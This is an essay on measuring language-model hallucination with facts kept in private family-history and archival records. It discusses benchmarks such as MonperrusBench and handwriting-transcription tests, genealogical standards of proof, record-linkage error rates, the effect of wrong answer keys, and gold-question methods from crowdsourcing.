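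The chatbots could also look things up. Claude named the family's own website as a source for 1715, so it was probably searching the web. Google's summary appeared above a list of search results, the first of which led to a family tree with the correct date. The historian worries that people will read the summary and never click. The test therefore fairly represents ordinary use, but it measures how well a product chooses between web pages that disagree and reveals little about what a model does when there is no page to find. Google also gave two different replies to the same question, which is a reason not to mark a model on a single try.

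None of these facts was private by 2026. An earlier post, also called *What Is All This Nonsense?*, mentions that the family's website published an article on Andreas's children in March 2018. The historian later found its text copied onto a new memorial page for Andreas on Find a Grave, a website for burial records. AI developers could then collect the family's research from either site.

### One man's biography

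People sometimes notice a mistake only because it concerns their own life or work, which they know better than any other subject. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a 2018 paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The study did not examine memory, and the figure appears nowhere in it. "I caught this only because the paper is mine," Illingworth writes.

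The software researcher Martin Monperrus built a benchmark, *MonperrusBench* (2026), from what he knows about himself. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in the reply. Thirteen models made no errors, 19 made between one and nine, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten, including an invented timeline of his life.

Many of the errors are easy to believe. GPT-4 gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Grok 4 gave him the wrong doctoral supervisor, awards he had never won and an interest in photography. Five models invented names for his research group, with acronyms such as STAMP and SWIT. DeepSeek's V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, which is real software by his former students, so an outside marker could easily have accepted the claim.

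The totals are less reliable than the individual errors. Monperrus reports 29 models in his abstract but lists 33 in his full results. He reports eight errors for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another. In the abstract, he also describes the GPT-5 family as free of hallucinations, although GPT-5.1 produced two.

A larger problem is that Monperrus counted errors without counting how many claims each model had made. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, eight times as long, and made the most. A model can therefore get a perfect score by writing two vague sentences. One version of Qwen replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus calls this correct, since he is not famous, but also a failure of another kind, and that model is missing from the results. Dividing the errors by the number of checkable claims would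 help, as would asking every model the same short questions about his birth, studies and jobs.

The test used one prompt and one subject, so small differences between models may also be chance. GPT-4o made two errors and the smaller GPT-4o mini made none, while Gemini 3 Pro made four and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. These results are too limited to show that smaller or older models are less prone to error. Monperrus plans to add other researchers, which would show whether such results hold for them too.

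Monperrus claims "perfect" ground truth because he is writing about himself. He is a better judge of his career than a website would be, but the facts are not private just because he knows them. A researcher's doctorate, employers and software are normally on the public record, and several models evidently had enough of that record to write an accurate biography. Of the errors he lists, only the one about photography concerns something that possibly nobody outside his circle knew. His report also prints the true answers next to many of the false ones, so a future model could learn them from the benchmark itself.

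### Letting a model do the marking

Reading 33 biographies by hand takes time, so Monperrus also tried using models as judges. He listed all the false statements he had found, gave each judge the list and one biography, and asked it to report which of the listed errors the biography contained. He then compared the judges' reports with his own marking.

Precision is the share of the judge's reported errors that were real, and recall is the share of the real errors that it found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

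| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

Three-quarters of GPT-4o mini's reports were false alarms, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely raised one. If a person will check the reports, Claude Opus 4.5 may be more useful than the judge with the best F1 because it missed fewer errors. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but won't see an error the judge missed.

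All of these figures are for errors that Monperrus had already found. The judge's instructions list false statements about him but no true ones. If next year's model writes that he was born in 1979, the judge will not flag the date, because it isn't on the list. Monperrus acknowledges that his method cannot detect new hallucinations. The F1 of 0.93 therefore measures how well Gemini 3 Pro matches sentences to a list, not how many errors it would miss in a new biography.

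Hobbyists' questions are easier to mark because each asks for one thing and the key gives the right answer. A judge can therefore mark any other answer wrong, even if nobody has given it before.

### Handwriting kept offline

A model can also invent things when it is given the evidence. The Hagenbuch historian gave ChatGPT a blurred photograph of the gravestone of Jacob Mosser, born in 1775, and asked it to bring out the details. ChatGPT returned a clear image of a similar stone with the name "Sarah Nichols" on it.

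The most careful tests with private material are those people have built from what they know. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately models transcribe old handwriting in *Unlocking the Archives*. The test set is 50 pages of letters, diaries, memoranda and legal papers from 1761 to 1827, mostly about the North American fur trade, in 33 people's handwriting. The researchers had collected the images for earlier projects, some from microfilm and some with a phone in a dark reading room. To the best of their knowledge, none of the pages had ever been online.

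They had first tried documents that were already online, but Gemini 1.5 Pro refused many of them with a "recitation" warning, a safeguard that Google says prevents the model from reproducing its training material. It rejected nearly every page they tried from well-known collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. Error rates on these compromised documents were several standard deviations lower than on the private pages. The warning can be wrong, since it also appeared about one time in 30 for one private page, a Montreal legal document with the same stock phrases as some papers on a website. But the difference in error rates is a good reason to test on documents that a model has not seen.

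Humphries and colleagues have kept the 50 pages private so they can reuse them. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.9 per cent of words wrong, counting every misplaced comma or capital letter as a wrong word. In late 2025, Humphries reported in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* that Gemini 3 Pro got 4.4 per cent wrong, or 1.3 per cent if errors of punctuation, capitalisation and the like were ignored. With those errors counted, Claude Opus 4.5 got 9 per cent wrong and OpenAI's model 23.5 per cent, no better than GPT-4o a year earlier.

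Most of Gemini's mistakes, 61 per cent, replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling or a missing capital. Another 6 per cent were wrong names and numbers. In an earlier post, *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, Humphries explains that a model cannot work out from the rest of a letter whether its writer was Richard Darby or Richard Derby. Birthdays are difficult for the same reason. But Gemini can usually read the name when it can see the page. Humphries defines hallucinations as words that do not derive from the text, and he found none in Gemini's transcriptions.

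That definition had already caused Humphries difficulty. In October 2025, he gave an unreleased Google model a page from the 1758 daybook of a merchant in Albany. One entry reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1", and the model changed 145 to "14 lb 5 oz". Humphries first thought the model had made this up, then checked the arithmetic. At 16 pence a pound (1 shilling and 4 pence), a total of 229 pence (19 shillings and 1 penny) buys 14.3125 pounds of sugar, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces. The model had broken its instruction to copy the text exactly, but the weight it gave was right and could be worked out from the page. A marker with only the literal transcription would have recorded a hallucination. Humphries could not get the model to do it again, so nobody knows how reliable this kind of inference was.

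Even this test set may no longer be private. Humphries says that he and Leddy cannot be sure what is in the training data. In 2024 they sent the pages through the companies' APIs, whose terms ruled out training on them. The October 2025 test ran five of the pages through Google's AI Studio web app, where different terms may apply.

Other people have run the same kind of test more casually. A commenter on languagehat's *AI and Handwriting Recognition* tried a model on unpublished manuscripts and found few errors, though the model had made up a whole crossed-out word where the page had a single letter. *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, from CDRH at the University of Nebraska, describes a trial with a tree-planting form that could serve as a private test only until early the next year, when it was due to go online. The historian Dan Cohen has tried successive models on one letter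 from 1850, but he has also printed its text in a newsletter. Anyone who wants to reuse a private document as a test can't publish its text, even to show how well a model did.

### The test nobody has run

Only the handwriting tests used records that their owners had reason to think no model had seen, and the model could look at the record in all of them. The tests that made models answer from memory used facts from novels, a wiki and a researcher's public career. None of these people has asked a model, without documents or web access, for a fact that exists only in a private record.

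Questions about published lore are a good way to measure how much a model knows about a subject with devoted fans. They measure hallucination only when the model can't answer them, and better models can answer more of them. In KapBench, only 13 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies could be used to measure its hallucination rate. In WoFBench, it answered all 17 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the test doesn't show how it would respond to a question it can't answer. Questions about facts recorded only in private notebooks do not run out in this way as models learn more.

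Humphries and Leddy could run the missing test with the pages they already have, by withholding the images from a model and asking it what a particular trader wrote in a particular letter.

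## How far hobbyists' records can be trusted

Humphries and Leddy can check a transcription against the page it came from. Most of what genealogists know is harder to check, because they have worked it out from several documents. The sexton's book shows that somebody called Thomas Averill is buried in the churchyard at Coldwell. The descendant inferred that he was the wheelwright from Marden Parva, and if that inference is wrong, the test will mark models against a false answer.

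### How a careful genealogist establishes a fact

Family historians once borrowed a legal rule, the preponderance of evidence, and accepted whichever account had better support. According to the Board for Certification of Genealogists, they dropped the rule because an accumulation of evidence is not always enough for proof. For example, five online trees that copied one another provide no more evidence than one. Between 1997 and 2000, the Board drew up a five-element replacement, the Genealogical Proof Standard.

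| Element | What it would require for Averill's grave |
|---|---|
| Reasonably exhaustive research | Reading the burial registers of every nearby parish and chapel, the death certificate, censuses and newspapers, as well as the sexton's book |
| Complete and accurate source citations | Noting who owns the book, which page has the entry and who photographed it |
| Thorough analysis and correlation | Working out who wrote the entry, when, and how he knew, then comparing it with the other documents |
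| Resolution of conflicting evidence | Explaining why an online tree gives Marden Parva as the place of burial |
| A soundly written conclusion based on the strongest evidence | Setting out the reasoning so that somebody else can find fault with it |

Genealogists classify both sources and the information in them. They call a source original if it is still in its first recorded form, and derivative if it is a transcript, abridgement, index or translation. In Evidence Explained's *QuickLesson 10*, the genealogist Elizabeth Shown Mills usually accepts a photograph of an original as its equivalent, but treats a transcript or database entry as a pointer to a more reliable source.

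Information is primary if it comes from somebody with first-hand knowledge, and secondary otherwise. One document often has both kinds. A death certificate, in Danko's example, usually gives primary information about the death but may give secondary information about the birth. The genealogist Thomas W. Jones therefore advises applying the terms to each piece of information and never to a whole document. The Coldwell sexton dug the grave, so his book has primary information about where it is, but the age of 61 is secondary because he was not present at Averill's birth.

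These labels alone don't establish how reliable a record is. Mills warns that a derivative source can be more reliable than an original, and secondary information more reliable than primary. For example, a sexton who wrote up his book from memory every Christmas would have produced an original source with first-hand information but many mistakes.

Many facts in private records will also have the weakness of resting on a single source, since a fact with several independent sources is more likely to have been published. "No single source can prove a point of history," according to Evidence Explained's *QuickLesson 2*, yet the place of Averill's burial rests on one notebook. The descendant cannot produce a second witness to the burial, but can at least check everything else in the entry.

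### Two men called Thomas Averill

Suppose two cousins, both wheelwrights, were named Thomas Averill. One was born in 1785 and lived in Marden Parva, and the other was born in 1787 and lived in Coldwell. Coldwell's sexton listed his graves only by year, and his entry for 1847 gives just the name, the trade, the age of 61 and the position of the grave. At first, the Coldwell man seems more likely to be the one buried there, because a sexton mostly buried people from his own parish and recorded ages were often wrong by a year or two.

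The descendant could separate the cousins in three steps.

1. A death certificate shows that Thomas Averill, wheelwright, died at Marden Parva in February 1847 aged 61. The age matches the sexton's entry, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the same relative may have given it to both the registrar and the sexton.
2. The 1851 census lists a Thomas Averill in Coldwell, a wheelwright aged 63, with a wife called Mary. If this is the cousin, he was still alive four years after the burial.
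3. The sexton placed the 1847 grave next to that of "Hannah, wife of Thos. Averill". The Marden Parva register records a marriage between Thomas Averill and Hannah Pike of Coldwell in 1809. The Coldwell baptism register names Thomas and Mary as the parents of children from 1812 onwards, so Hannah, who died in 1839, was not the cousin's wife.

None of these documents identifies the man in the grave by itself, but together they leave only one candidate. They also explain why he is buried in Coldwell, beside his wife, who came from there.

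If the descendant had never heard of the cousin, the entry would have seemed to need no proof, and the descendant could easily have made a mistake. *Automated Linking of Historical Data* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2019) describes how a computer program can make the same mistake. Two John Smiths live in the United States in 1880, but only one appears in the army records that the program starts from. He then leaves the country. The 1900 census lists only the other John Smith, and the program links the soldier to him. Having only one candidate is not evidence that he is the right one, which is why the standard starts with exhaustive research. If the descendant could not rule out the cousin, the item should not go into the test.

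### Mistakes in the documents

Even a contributor who has found the right person may have the wrong facts about them. Census-takers counted St Louis twice in 1880, so researchers could compare two official records of the same people. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that nearly 46 per cent of first names did not match exactly. Birthplaces differed in 8 per cent of cases, and parents' birthplaces in nearly a fifth.

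Copying adds more mistakes. The genealogy companies Ancestry and FamilySearch each transcribed the 1940 census, and Bailey and colleagues found that the two transcriptions had different surnames in a quarter of the records. Ages are also unreliable because people rounded them. Abramitzky and colleagues calculate that close to 30 per cent of people in the 1860 census were listed with an age ending in 0 or 5, when about 20 per cent should have been.

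Some people also changed their details on purpose. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of people in the US census who gave Germany or Austria as their birthplace fell by roughly 40 per cent. In *Combining family history and machine learning to link historical records*, Price, Buckles and colleagues say they think many people changed their answer because of wartime discrimination.

A relative can often identify a person despite such errors. Buckles, Haws and colleagues (2023), in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, give the example of a woman whom the census lists as Delila A Jenkins in 1870, Deliah M Jinkins in 1880, Minnie Sharone in 1900, Minnie Shearom in 1910 and Minnie Sherman in 1920. A family historian can connect the first of these names with the last because the same relatives keep appearing around her, whereas no program that compares names would connect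 them.

Given these error rates, questions about places are better for a test than questions about ages or spellings. A contributor can also ask what is written in a document instead of what happened. "What age does the burial entry give?" has a definite answer even if the sexton was wrong, but a family historian is less likely to ask a chatbot this kind of question.

### How often genealogists identify the right person

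The Genealogical Proof Standard describes good work but gives no estimate of how often such work is wrong. Economists have come closer to an estimate while studying other questions, such as whether the sons of poor fathers grew rich. To do this, they have to find the same people in censuses decades apart, and the old American censuses have no identity numbers. They use programs that match names, ages and birthplaces, but these often leave a difficult choice. Abramitzky and colleagues give the real example of Paul Coulter, a three-year-old from Kansas who was in Iowa in 1915. The possible matches in the 1940 census are Paul Coater, 28, and Paul Courter, 29, both from Kansas.

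To judge the programs, economists needed links they could trust, which they got from trained staff and genealogists. Their use of genealogists' links is the strongest precedent for treating hobbyists' conclusions as an answer key.

Bailey and colleagues used LIFE-M, a project whose staff searched the 1940 census for 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina birth certificates. Two people reviewed each boy separately and were told to reject any link they were not completely certain of. If they disagreed, three more people reviewed him. The staff found 45 per cent of the boys. When a program chose differently from the staff, two reviewers saw both choices among other close candidates, without knowing where each had come from. These reviewers rejected 15 to 37 per cent of the links made by leading programs and about 4 per cent of those made by the staff.

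Price and colleagues took their links from hobbyists on FamilySearch's free website, where all users edit one family tree and attach records to the people in it. Attaching two census records to the same person creates a link, and by 2023 users had made more than 317 million. Several teams have checked samples of these links or of LIFE-M's.

| Study | Links checked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
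| Bailey and colleagues | 241 by LIFE-M staff | Researchers at Brigham Young University (BYU) found the same boys independently | 93.4% agreement |
| Bailey and colleagues | 1,043 by LIFE-M staff | Comparison with FamilySearch users' links | 96.7% agreement |
| Price and colleagues | 1,060 that both groups had made | Research assistants settled disagreements without knowing who had made each link | Users 98% correct, LIFE-M staff 95% |
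| Price and colleagues | 350 by users | Research assistants searched for each person again | Found 94% of them, and agreed with the users on 99% of those |
| Buckles and colleagues | 440 by users | Research assistants judged each link from the census records | 98% correct |

The hobbyists did at least as well as trained staff, making about two mistakes in every hundred links. Price and colleagues trusted the hobbyists' links enough to train a program on them. They estimate that about 7 per cent of the links in the resulting data set, the Census Tree, are false. They also cite a DNA study of Geni, a similar website, which found very few false parents in its users' trees.

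But these figures probably overstate how reliable family trees are. Most of the checks cover only people whom both sides found, and Price and colleagues acknowledge that users' links are likely to be the easier ones. The links are also not entirely the users' own work. FamilySearch's software suggests matches to them, and *Achieving Complete Coverage for the 1910 U.S. Census on the Family Tree* (Price and Richins, 2023) describes a tool that adds families to the tree automatically.

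A small error rate also adds up over a pedigree. If each step back were right 98 per cent of the time and the mistakes were independent, a line of ten steps would be error-free only 82 per cent of the time. This may help to reconcile the economists' results with specialists' low opinion of online trees. Evidence Explained's *The Academic's QuickGuide to Family History* complains that even the best academic journals print convenient genealogical claims from the internet that no genealogist would believe.

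When a hobbyist's records are private, their facts stay out of a model's training text, but nobody else can correct the mistakes in them, as relatives who share an ancestor can do for each other on FamilySearch.

### Whether human links deserve to be the standard

Abramitzky and colleagues disagree with Bailey and colleagues about how good the programs are. Abramitzky and colleagues found that one standard program agreed with FamilySearch users on 95 per cent of links, and another on nearly 98 per cent. The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because these percentages cover only men who also had links on the family tree. The first program linked about 11 million men, but only 3.39 million of them had such links. If it matched a man whom no genealogist had researched to the wrong person, the comparison would not count that as an error.

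The teams worked in parallel and commented on each other's drafts. Abramitzky and colleagues hesitate to call any hand-made link the truth. They object that the 2017 and 2019 drafts by Bailey and colleagues counted a program's link as false whenever the staff had chosen a different person or nobody, even though the staff could have been wrong. The published version partly addresses this, because reviewers in the line-up were free to choose the program's link, and they overturned the staff's decision for fewer than 2 per cent of the boys. But staff told to reject uncertain links will also reject some true ones, so some of the links counted as the programs' errors may be unproven rather than false.

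Bailey and colleagues answer this better with a test that involves no human judgement. They took the boys' birth records, removed 15 per cent to stand for deaths, emigration and people the census had missed, and damaged the rest with misspellings and rounded ages. They then mixed in the records of millions of boys from neighbouring states. The correct links were now known, and the programs still got 11 to 33 per cent wrong. The result depends on how realistic the damage was, but it suggests that the human reviewers had mostly been rejecting real mistakes.

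An experiment by Abramitzky and colleagues is more useful for deciding which hobbyists to trust. In an earlier twenty-year project, professional genealogists had linked Union Army veterans to the 1900 census using pension files, obituaries and gravestone databases, often spending days on one man. Abramitzky and colleagues had an undergraduate and an assistant professor link the same veterans using only names, years of birth and states of birth. About 25 per cent of their links differed from the genealogists'. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the links made by the most cautious linking programs differed, but those programs linked far fewer veterans.

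People with the same few details as a program were no more reliable than the program, so the genealogists' advantage came largely from having more documents. Someone running a test should therefore give more weight to the evidence supplied with an item than to how many years the contributor has spent on the family. If a contributor has matched Averill to a grave by name and age alone, an error rate of 2 per cent is far too optimistic, and 25 per cent may be closer.

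### Ambiguous names and conflicting sources

A contributor who knows the right answer can still write an ambiguous question. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) examined three popular sets of questions about obscure subjects (PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA). They found that between 8 and 30 per cent of the long-tail questions were about a person or thing that shared its name with another. When they rewrote the questions to make clear which one was meant, models' accuracy rose by up to 24.7 per cent, so some of the earlier errors came from the questions rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

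An ambiguous question can also make a true answer look like a hallucination. If the item asked only where Thomas Averill the wheelwright was buried, a model could correctly name the Coldwell cousin's grave and be marked wrong. Including the village, the date of death and the age in the question prevents this. Genealogists are well placed to write questions this specific, since much of their work is telling namesakes apart.

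Sources that disagree cause a different problem. Pan and colleagues' ElephantBench has 1,094 questions, all about facts with at least two published versions. They used a language model to look for contradictions between web documents, sampled 4,127 of them and generated two questions from each. Human reviewers made the final check. The best model in this closed-book test, Kimi K3, gave every listed version for 52.4 per cent of the questions and only some versions for another 45.3 per cent. Models were more likely to leave out the version that appeared in fewer documents.

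A key with only one date would therefore treat many models as inventing an answer they had learned from a published source. Listing every published version is not a good solution either, as some sample questions from Pan and colleagues show. One asks for Barack Obama's reported birthplace, and the key lists both Honolulu and Mombasa. A model that answers only "Honolulu" gets credit for partial recall, while one that also repeats the debunked conspiracy theory about Mombasa gets full credit. Another key includes 26 April 1564, the date of Shakespeare's baptism, as a birth date for him. A third accepts both 13 and 15 deaths in the Columbine shooting, where the higher figure includes the two gunmen.

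Pan and colleagues measured how much of the published record a model remembers, and they acknowledge that some versions may be errors or misinformation. A hallucination test needs someone to decide between the versions, which is the fourth element of the Genealogical Proof Standard. The Hagenbuch family's historian could do this for Andreas's date of birth by tracing the wrong year to one ancestor's book. The answer key should list the rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them. If the contributor cannot decide, the key should accept either version, or the organisers should drop the question. For Columbine, it would be enough to ask how many victims there were.

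### What a wrong key does to a score

Some wrong keys will get through whatever the organisers do, as they have in benchmarks that paid experts prizes for questions. The damage depends mainly on how often the model is right. Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *w* the share it answers wrongly and *e* the share of keys that are wrong. If the mistakes in the key have nothing to do with the model, it loses credit for e × c of its answers, so

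measured share of wrong answers ≈ w + e × c.

The formula ignores the small chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. The table shows the effect on two imaginary models when 5 per cent of the keys are wrong.

| | Model that knows most answers | Model that knows few answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Abstained | 15% | 55% |
| Marked right | 76% | 4.75% |
| Marked wrong | 9% | 40.25% |
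| True hallucination rate | 25% | 42.1% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 37.5% | 42.3% |

The better model appears to make nearly twice as many mistakes as it really does, while the worse model's score barely changes. Errors in the answer key can even reverse a ranking. A model that is right on 30 per cent of questions and wrong on 7 per cent would be marked wrong on 8.5 per cent and seem to make fewer mistakes than the model in the first column.

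Faulty answer keys can significantly affect the results of existing tests of published facts. If 2 per cent of the keys in AA-Omniscience were faulty, they would account for about a quarter of the wrong answers recorded for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Errors in the answer key matter much less for never-published facts, because a model is seldom right about such facts anyway. These errors do more harm when the organisers use private answers to look for leaks, since a model that had seen the true answer would be marked wrong.

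Organisers can correct for random mistakes if they know how common the mistakes are. A second genealogist could rework a sample of the items to estimate *e*, the share with bad keys. Organisers could then divide the measured accuracy by 1 − *e* to estimate the true accuracy, *c*, and subtract *e* × *c* from the measured share of wrong answers. The estimate of *e* will be rough unless the sample is large. For example, five bad keys in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 11 per cent.

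### When the model and the key share a mistake

This correction fails if the key and the model's answer repeat the same mistake. Mills describes an 1815 Virginia marriage bond for William Mills and Drusilla Kemp. In 1979 an amateur historian supplied a doctored copy in which the bond's guarantor appears to state his relationship to the couple. The false relationship misled researchers for more than thirty years. A contributor who relied on that copy would write a wrong key, and a model trained on family histories that relied on it would give the same wrong answer.

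Mistakes of this kind make models look better than they are. Suppose that 5 per cent of the answer keys repeat errors from online trees, and that on those questions a model gives the same error 60 per cent of the time and the truth 10 per cent of the time. The marker will count false answers as right on 3 per cent of all questions, and true answers as wrong on 0.5 per cent. The model's measured accuracy will therefore be 2.5 percentage points too high, and a model that had learned more of the errors would gain more.

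The scores don't reveal this, because the model's agreement looks like confirmation of the key. Gold questions can expose a careless contributor, but not if the answers to those questions come from the same trees. The best protection is evidence that goes back to an original document or a photograph of one, which would have exposed the false bond here. Unpublished facts are safer, because neither the contributor nor the model could have copied them from the web.

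Answer keys based on private records can still contain a model's errors, because a contributor may use a model to read the document, as Lyn James did with Richard Beaton's will. If a model reads "Darby" in a private letter as the more common "Derby", the error goes into the answer key. Another model, asked the question without the letter, may well guess "Derby" too and be marked right. Contributors should read the names and numbers in their documents themselves, and send a photograph of the document so that somebody else can check them.

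## Gold questions in crowdsourcing and citizen science

A second genealogist could catch most wrong keys by reworking every item from the documents, but few organisers could find enough genealogists. Companies that pay strangers to label data online have a similar problem, as do scientists who ask volunteers to sort photographs. Many of them mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, into the real work and judge each person by how many of these they answer correctly.

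The organisers of a hallucination test could use gold questions to test both the model and the contributor. The question about Thomas Averill's grave tests the model, because the organisers have the answer and mark the model's reply against it. To test the contributor, they could use, for example, a page from a burial register that professional genealogists have already read.

### CrowdFlower's method

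*Programmatic Gold* (Oleson et al., 2011) describes how CrowdFlower, a company that gave small online tasks to paid workers, checked their work. New workers started with training questions and got feedback on their mistakes. After that, CrowdFlower kept mixing gold questions in with the real ones without marking them, and workers whose accuracy on them fell below a threshold could not continue. Workers could also contest an answer key they thought was wrong.

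*SemStyle* (2018), a study of software that writes image captions in different styles, had CrowdFlower workers rate the captions and set the accuracy threshold on gold questions at 70 per cent. Workers consistently got a few gold questions wrong, so the researchers revised or dropped those questions. They also turned some ordinary questions into gold questions when all three workers had given the same answer. CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how much each worker could do.

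Organisers of a hallucination test could treat repeated disagreement with an answer key as a sign that the key may be wrong. If several good models confidently name the same churchyard and the key names another, somebody should recheck the documents before marking the models wrong. This takes little effort and is worth doing even though the models may all have learned the same mistake from online family trees.

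Writing gold questions by hand is slow, so CrowdFlower also made them by altering data it knew to be correct. This puts an error in a known place, and the organisers can choose a type of error that people often miss. For family historians, they could change "Derby" to "Darby" in a checked transcription of a letter and ask whether it matches the photograph. They could also alter dates. Until 1752 the English year began on 25 March, so a baptism that the register dates to February 1740 took place in February 1741 by modern reckoning, and a contributor who doesn't know this will get many dates wrong.

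Gold questions become less effective with reuse, because workers who recognise them can answer them carefully and rush everything else. In an example from Oleson and colleagues, accuracy fell from 97 to 85 per cent as workers learned the gold questions that a job had reused. Contamination makes published benchmarks less effective in much the same way, except that it raises a model's score.

Telling people how they did on the gold questions can improve their work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers to draw a box around every face in photographs with up to 14 faces. They tried adjusting the pay to the number of faces, paying bonuses, splitting up the task, having workers improve each other's boxes, and giving regular feedback on gold questions. Only the feedback improved quality. The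 best version of it, which included warnings and bonuses based on the gold results, raised the accuracy of the boxes by about 7 per cent.

Organisers could train contributors this way, as long as they have enough gold questions to reveal some of the answers. They should never do it with a model they are testing, because telling a chatbot that Averill is buried at Coldwell sends the answer to the company that runs the chatbot.

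### A contributor who gets 18 out of 20

Suppose a contributor answers 20 gold questions and gets 18 right. The obvious estimate of the contributor's accuracy is 90 per cent, but 20 questions are not many. A common way to allow for this is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the test. After *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, the estimate becomes

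(a + 1) / (a + b + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 0.86.

There is then a 95 per cent probability that the true accuracy is between about 0.70 and 0.97, so the contributor may be excellent or may get nearly a third of such questions wrong. If the organisers double the number of questions and the contributor gets 36 out of 40, the range only narrows to between 0.77 and 0.96.

A short test is better at excluding bad contributors than at identifying very good ones. Someone guessing between two possible answers would reach the 70 per cent threshold, 14 out of 20, only about 6 per cent of the time, while someone who is right nine times out of ten would almost always pass. But 70 per cent is much too low for a person who writes answer keys, since even 5 per cent of wrong keys can badly distort the scores of a model that knows most of the answers. To be 95 per cent sure that a contributor's accuracy is above 95 per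 cent, starting from the same prior, organisers would need 58 right answers with no mistakes, and few volunteers would tolerate such a long test.

The result is also only a rough guide to the contributor's own items. People will probably offer the facts they are surest of, and they know their own parish better than the one in the test. They may take more care when they know somebody is testing them.

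### The square-root rule

Gold questions take up time that volunteers could spend on real ones. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how to divide volunteers' time between the two. In their simplest model, people estimate a number such as a price, and each answer is the true value plus the person's bias plus random noise. The organisers use the gold questions to estimate each person's bias, subtract it from that person's other answers, and average the corrected answers to each question.

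If everyone answers ℓ questions and *k* of them are gold, the expected squared error is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

More gold makes the top smaller, because the organisers know the biases better. It also makes the bottom smaller, because fewer answers are left for the real questions. The error is lowest when *k* is close to the square root of ℓ. For 100 questions, the formula gives these results:

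| Gold questions out of 100 | Squared error compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 times |
| 4 | 1.07 times |
| 9 | 1 (the minimum) |
| 25 | 1.14 times |
| 50 | 1.67 times |

Anywhere from four to 25 gold questions is reasonable, while using one is about as bad as using 50. If people differ in both their bias and how erratic they are, the best number rises to roughly √(3ℓ), or about 15 to 17 when the total number of questions, ℓ, is 100.

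Liu and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of real answers. It worked well for 386 people who had predicted the winning margins in 245 American football games. For 155 students who had guessed the prices of 80 household items, the best number of gold questions was somewhat higher than the rule predicted, though following the rule added little error. Every student tended to guess too low, and gold questions could correct this bias in a way that averaging more of their guesses could not.

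The rule is less useful for deciding whether to trust one contributor, because it minimises the error in answers that several people have given to the same question, and a contributor's item has only one author. A contributor with 100 questions to answer would get about ten gold ones, and a score of nine out of ten would be consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 59 to 98 per cent.

### Working out the answers from agreement

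Organisers who have no gold questions can have several people answer the same question and take the majority answer. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that this often fails when a few experts are outnumbered. Giving the experts more weight would be better, but without gold questions the organisers don't know which people are experts.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the answers and the experts' error rates together. They developed it for medical records, and one of their examples had five anaesthetists rating the same patients' fitness for surgery. Ipeirotis (2011), a computer scientist who works on crowdsourcing, gives the method in four steps:

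1. Choose a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority answer.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

A simplified example shows how this can overturn a majority. Five people look at photographs of ten burial entries and decide whether each refers to the wheelwright from Marden Parva. On the tenth entry, A and B say yes while C, D and E say no, so the majority answer is no. The table starts with each person's score against the majority answers.

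| Reader | Agrees with the majority | Odds of being right | Agrees after the tenth answer changes | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 to 1 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 to 1 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 2.33 to 1 | 6 of 10 | 1.5 to 1 |
| D | 7 of 10 | 2.33 to 1 | 6 of 10 | 1.5 to 1 |
| E | 7 of 10 | 2.33 to 1 | 6 of 10 | 1.5 to 1 |

If the readers make mistakes independently, and yes and no were equally likely to begin with, we can multiply their odds. For the tenth entry, A and B give yes a weight of 4 × 4 = 16. The other three give no a weight of 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or about 12.7, so yes is now slightly ahead. Changing the answer to yes improves A's and B's records and worsens the others', so in the next round yes wins by 81 to about 3.4. The other nine answers stay the same.

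This version settles on an answer too quickly when the lead is narrow. The full method would carry forward a 56 per cent probability of yes from the first round. It also keeps separate error rates for different kinds of mistake. Ipeirotis describes a worker who sorted websites into categories and put nearly all of them in G. The worker was right about 99.9 per cent of the sites that belonged in G but less than 1 per cent of those that belonged in X. A family historian who assumed that everybody was buried in their own parish would similarly have respectable overall accuracy but be unable to spot exceptions.

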